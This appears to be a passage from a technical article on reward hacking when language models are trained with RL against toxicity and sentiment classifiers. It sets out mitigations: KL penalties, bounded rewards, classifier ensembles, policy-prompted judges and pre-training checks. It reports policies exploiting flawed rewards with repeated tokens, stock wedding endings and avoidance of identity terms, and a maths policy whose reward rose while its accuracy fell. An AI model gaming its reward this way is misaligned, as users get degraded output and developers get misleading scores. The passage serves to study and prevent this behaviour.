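Their KL target was a loose 18 nats, which would allow the policy to always write an output that the reference model would write once in 66 million attempts. With the penalty, the printed samples are mostly readable but sound like office reports. For example, the policy continued "I am 99 percent sure it was someone being" with "advisor, guiding the team, and responsible for the team's budget". Without the penalty, it produced repeated text such as "prec prec prec". Training on identity labels had not taught the classifier to give such text a low score.

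### Bounding the score

Log-odds have no upper limit, so a developer might cap the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes

reward = σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the unbounded score of the policy's output and r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. The reward lies between 0 and 1 and is 0.5 when the two scores are equal. With several reference answers, the method averages the results.

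In the earlier wedding example, a wedding ending had log-odds of 8 and the usual happy ending had 6. With raw log-odds as the reward and β = 0.2, weddings rose from 0.1% of endings to 96%. If the usual ending serves as the reference answer, it gets a reward of σ(0) = 0.50 and the wedding gets σ(2) = 0.88. This difference multiplies the share of weddings by e^(0.38/0.2), or 6.7, which raises it to 0.7%. Even an infinite score could multiply an ending's frequency relative to the usual one by at most 12.

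Using the plain probability as the reward limits wedding text even more, but that reward is nearly flat for text that already scores well. The centred version is steepest at the reference answer's score, so the policy still gets a useful training signal at the start.

A bound limits the gain from adding more happy words, but it doesn't change which of two texts scores higher. A harmless sentence about a gay man still gets a lower reward than the same sentence about a tall man. How much the bound helps also depends on the other settings. With β = 0.02, the wedding's advantage of 0.38 becomes a factor of e¹⁹, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can also enlarge small differences.

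### Combining several classifiers

Averaging several classifiers helps when they make different mistakes. Suppose each score is the sum of a text's true quality, an error that all the classifiers share and an error specific to that classifier. If the specific errors are independent and have equal variance, averaging n classifiers reduces the variance from these errors to 1/n of its value for a single classifier. Adding classifiers does not reduce the shared error.

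*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that combining several learned reward models reduced overoptimisation. It helped more when the models were pretrained from different random seeds than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Some exploits still worked because all the reward models made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) points out that developers often fine-tune all the reward models in an ensemble from the same base model, which makes such shared errors more likely.

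Agreement between classifiers also doesn't show that the score is right. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that disagreement between judges reveals their individual errors but not the error they share. Suppose three classifiers give a harmless sentence about a gay man toxicity scores of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, and each gives the matching sentence about a tall man 0.05. The average gap between the sentences is 0.25, but a developer who looked only for disagreement between the classifiers would see little reason to worry. Perspective and Detoxify would be a poor pair because they share Jigsaw's labels and may therefore share errors.

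In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several models judged a policy's answers to school mathematics problems. Their combined reward was smoother than a single judge's, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, as had happened with a single judge. The policy had apparently learned to produce answers that all the judges rewarded.

A developer who uses several classifiers could base the reward on the worst score instead of the average. A toxic text that one classifier misses then still gets a low reward if another flags it. But a harmless text also gets a low reward if any one classifier flags it. If three classifiers each flag a different 3% of harmless text, the combination flags 9%.

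### Adding terms for meaning and fluency

A second term can protect something that the classifier ignores. *Text Detoxification* trains a model to rewrite toxic sentences with the reward

R = λ × (probability that the rewrite is non-toxic) + (similarity to the original)

A sentence-comparison network measures the similarity. This term protects the original meaning only if λ, the weight on the non-toxic probability, isn't too large. Suppose a faithful rewrite has a non-toxic probability of 0.90 and a similarity of 0.85, and a vague one has 0.99 and 0.50. With λ = 1, the faithful rewrite gets the higher reward, 1.75 against 1.49. With λ = 5, the vague one does, with 5.45 against 5.35, so a difference of 0.09 in non-toxic probability between two probably harmless texts outweighs a large loss of meaning.

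The paper tested several values of λ with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and graded the results with a different toxicity classifier. Raising λ from 1 to 5 increased the share of non-toxic rewrites from 92.9% to 96.0% and lowered average similarity from 84.5 to 82.4 out of 100. At λ = 7, the non-toxic share fell to 95.2%. The paper suggests that the reward classifier misses subtle toxicity that the grading classifier detects. That is plausible, but the drop is five of the 671 test sentences and could be chance.

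Rewarding similarity leaves another shortcut, because a polite version of a hostile sentence keeps its meaning. If the classifier doesn't recognise veiled hostility, the policy earns both the similarity reward and the classifier reward for that version. *Text Detoxification* reports that its models handle implicit toxicity badly and attributes this to a lack of such examples in the training data.

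The reward also has no term for fluency. When a model had only imitated human examples, 93.1% of its rewrites passed an automatic grammar check, compared with 88.4% after the full method with GRPO. Human rewrites passed at about the same rate (88.2%), so the drop was tolerable here. The KL penalty probably helped to limit it.

Some developers reward fluency directly, measured as low perplexity under an ordinary language model. This blocks strings of unrelated words but not stock phrases, which are easy to predict. It could also add a dialect bias of its own, since GPT-2's perplexity is higher on African American English than on mainstream English with the same meaning. Rewarding distinct words prevents loops within a text, but the model could still end every story with a wedding, described in different words each time.

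### KL strength, stopping and retraining

A stronger KL penalty reduces the effect of correct scores as well as mistaken ones. Suppose the reward is one minus the toxicity score, an abusive reply scores 0.95 and a harmless one 0.05, and the word "gay" adds 0.24 to a harmless sentence's score, as it did on average in the 2025 audit. Making the abuse a thousand times rarer relative to the harmless reply requires a penalty coefficient β of 0.13, which also makes the harmless sentence with "gay" about six times rarer relative to the version without it. Limiting that second effect to a factor of 1.5 requires β = 0.59, but then the abuse becomes less than five times rarer. Improving one figure without worsening the other requires a more accurate score.

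Gao and colleagues found that stopping training early has much the same effect. To know when to stop, a developer needs a measure that falls when the text gets worse. In the mathematics experiment, the share of correct answers would have worked for this purpose, but the reward would not have. For toxicity or sentiment, the nearest equivalent is to have people rate outputs from several points in the training run.

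Developers can also pause training, have people label the policy's own outputs, and retrain the classifier on them. This finds overrated text with few labels. In the earlier example, training raised the share of overrated bad text from one in a thousand to 73%, so a hundred outputs from the reference model would probably contain none of it, while a hundred from the trained policy would contain about 73. The number of labels need not be huge, since 5,000 human choices were enough for Ziegler and colleagues to beat the Amazon classifier.

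The same procedure is bad at finding false positives. If the policy has stopped writing about gay people, its outputs contain few harmless sentences about them to relabel. The sample should therefore include outputs from the reference model, especially those with low rewards. Human labels can also bring back the dialect problem, since Mire and colleagues found a bias against AAE in reward models trained on human preferences.

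### Replacing the classifier with a written policy

A developer can give a language model that judges text against written instructions context that Perspective never received, such as the user's message. The model may then recognise "Yes, they all are" as agreement with an insult. The definition of toxicity is also explicit, and the developer can change it without collecting new labels.

Hartmann and colleagues note in their 2026 review that this lets whoever writes the instructions choose the definition, and that people track versions of prompts no more carefully than versions of models. For a reward, the prompt and the model both have to stay fixed. If a provider updates the judge halfway through a run, the policy starts learning a different standard. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open models with clear versions and ask researchers to disclose a judge's settings and prompt.

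A judge that is given a definition may still apply it badly. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) gave three recent models HateXplain's own definitions of hateful, offensive and normal posts. The table shows how often each model marked a post as hate speech when it mentioned a protected group but the labellers had not called it hateful.

| Judge | Definitions only | With learned rules |
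| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 40.9% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48.9% | 33.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 26.3% |

A stronger model wrote the rules from Gemini Flash-Lite's results on 480 labelled posts. The rules are exceptions for Flash-Lite to check before deciding that a post broke the policy, and they also helped the other two judges. Some of the posts were offensive without being hateful, so part of the error comes from confusing insults with hate, a distinction that HateXplain's labellers often disagreed about too.

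Given only the definitions, Gemini Flash-Lite wrongly marked 14% of the posts mentioning women, 31% of those mentioning gay people and 58% of those mentioning Islam. The rules cut the first two figures to zero and the third to 21%, but the judge still got seven of eleven posts about Jewish people wrong, down from nine. On a second dataset, where the judge had mostly missed implied bias, new rules raised accuracy from 73% to 80%, but wrongly marked posts about the tracked groups rose from two to five out of 27. Rules learned from a dataset's labels correct the errors that are common in that dataset, and they also reproduce its labellers' judgement.

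A judge may also keep applying standards from its earlier training. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) asked two small models which tweets to remove, first with no policy and then with instructions to remove only explicit dehumanisation based on protected characteristics. Of the tweets each model had first chosen to remove, Llama 3.1 8B changed its decision on 51% and Mistral 7B on 73%. When Llama did not change, it gave its old answer an average probability of 80%, so these decisions were not borderline. Fine-tuning on 1,500 examples raised the share that Llama changed to 61% but lowered Mistral's to 64%. Both models are old, and stronger ones may follow instructions better, but a developer should test this before relying on the written policy to define the reward.

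Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, are harder still. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared the output of eight language models and moderation systems with the judgements of people from the communities concerned, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Agreement (Cohen's kappa) ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance. One guard model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use.

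When a sentence was added to the policy of another guard model, ShieldGemma, stating that reclaimed language was not a violation, its violation scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. A moderator with a fixed cut-off would see far fewer false positives. In reinforcement learning, however, the part of the fall common to both uses cancels out, which leaves an average improvement of only 0.07. The labellers also assumed that each post's author belonged to the group. A chatbot doesn't belong to one, so somebody has to decide whether it should write such words at all, and accuracy tests can't settle that question.

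*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) gave eight open models a published definition with examples and found that guiding their reasoning step by step could help them apply it. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, that read a written policy but return a probability or a choice instead of generated text. This output would be easy to use as a reward. Jev matched or beat specialised systems in several settings, and it generally improved when it was also given similar past decisions. For Laya, past decisions often changed how readily it flagged posts without making it better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. A language model trained on its scores would then learn little more from them.

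### A check before training

A developer can find many of these faults before training by scoring a few hundred texts, with the scores in the form that training will use. For two texts that ought to score the same, e^(gap/β) is the factor by which the optimal policy would raise the probability of the higher-scoring text relative to the other, where gap is the difference between their scores and β is the value planned for training.

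| Check | Warning sign | What it would have caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| minimal pairs for words, identity and dialect | a large factor between equally harmless texts | "stupid" in the complaint about an essay; "gay man"; "his ass"; fears that prove unfounded |
| empty and repetitive text | a reward near or above that of ordinary text | the teacher's empty messages; "easily easily easily"; "prec prec prec" |
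| reading the best of many samples | the same phrase or ending across unrelated prompts | the weddings; "I highly recommend this movie" |
| a separate metric | the reward rises while the metric stalls or falls | the legal answers that got worse as their reward rose |
| human ratings by group | harmless text from one group scores worse | the comment about gay relatives; continuations of AAE tweets |

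Minimal pairs need to cover every label that contributes to the reward. In Ghimire's test of toxic-bert, AAE tweets scored on average 8.8 times as high for "identity hate" as mainstream ones, a much larger gap than for toxicity. Pairs written by speakers of both dialects would isolate the effect of dialect better than those unmatched tweets.

To deal with empty text, the developer should add up the reward over a whole conversation, because the teacher's empty messages showed an advantage only in the total.

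The developer can generate 1,000 outputs from the reference model for each of 20 unrelated prompts and read the highest-scoring one for each. If the reference model ends one story in a thousand with a wedding and the classifier scores weddings above everything else, about 13 of the 20 selected outputs will be weddings. This previews only the early part of a long training run. The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from the reference model is about ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. Reaching the 18 nats that Faal and colleagues allowed would take about 180 million samples per prompt, so the developer needs to repeat the reading during training.

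The separate metric should use a different network trained on different labels, and it should also pass the minimal-pair test. Otherwise it may reward the same avoidance of identity terms that the developer is trying to detect.

Human ratings take the most work. Raters should judge outputs that mention their own group or use their dialect, and the developer should compare their answers with the classifier's scores separately for each group. Telling a false-positive rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 harmless texts per group. If the groups disagree about what is harmless, the developer has to choose whose judgement counts before training starts, for example by setting the make-up of a jury, as Gordon and colleagues did. Otherwise the reward will reflect whichever judgements the classifier has already learned.
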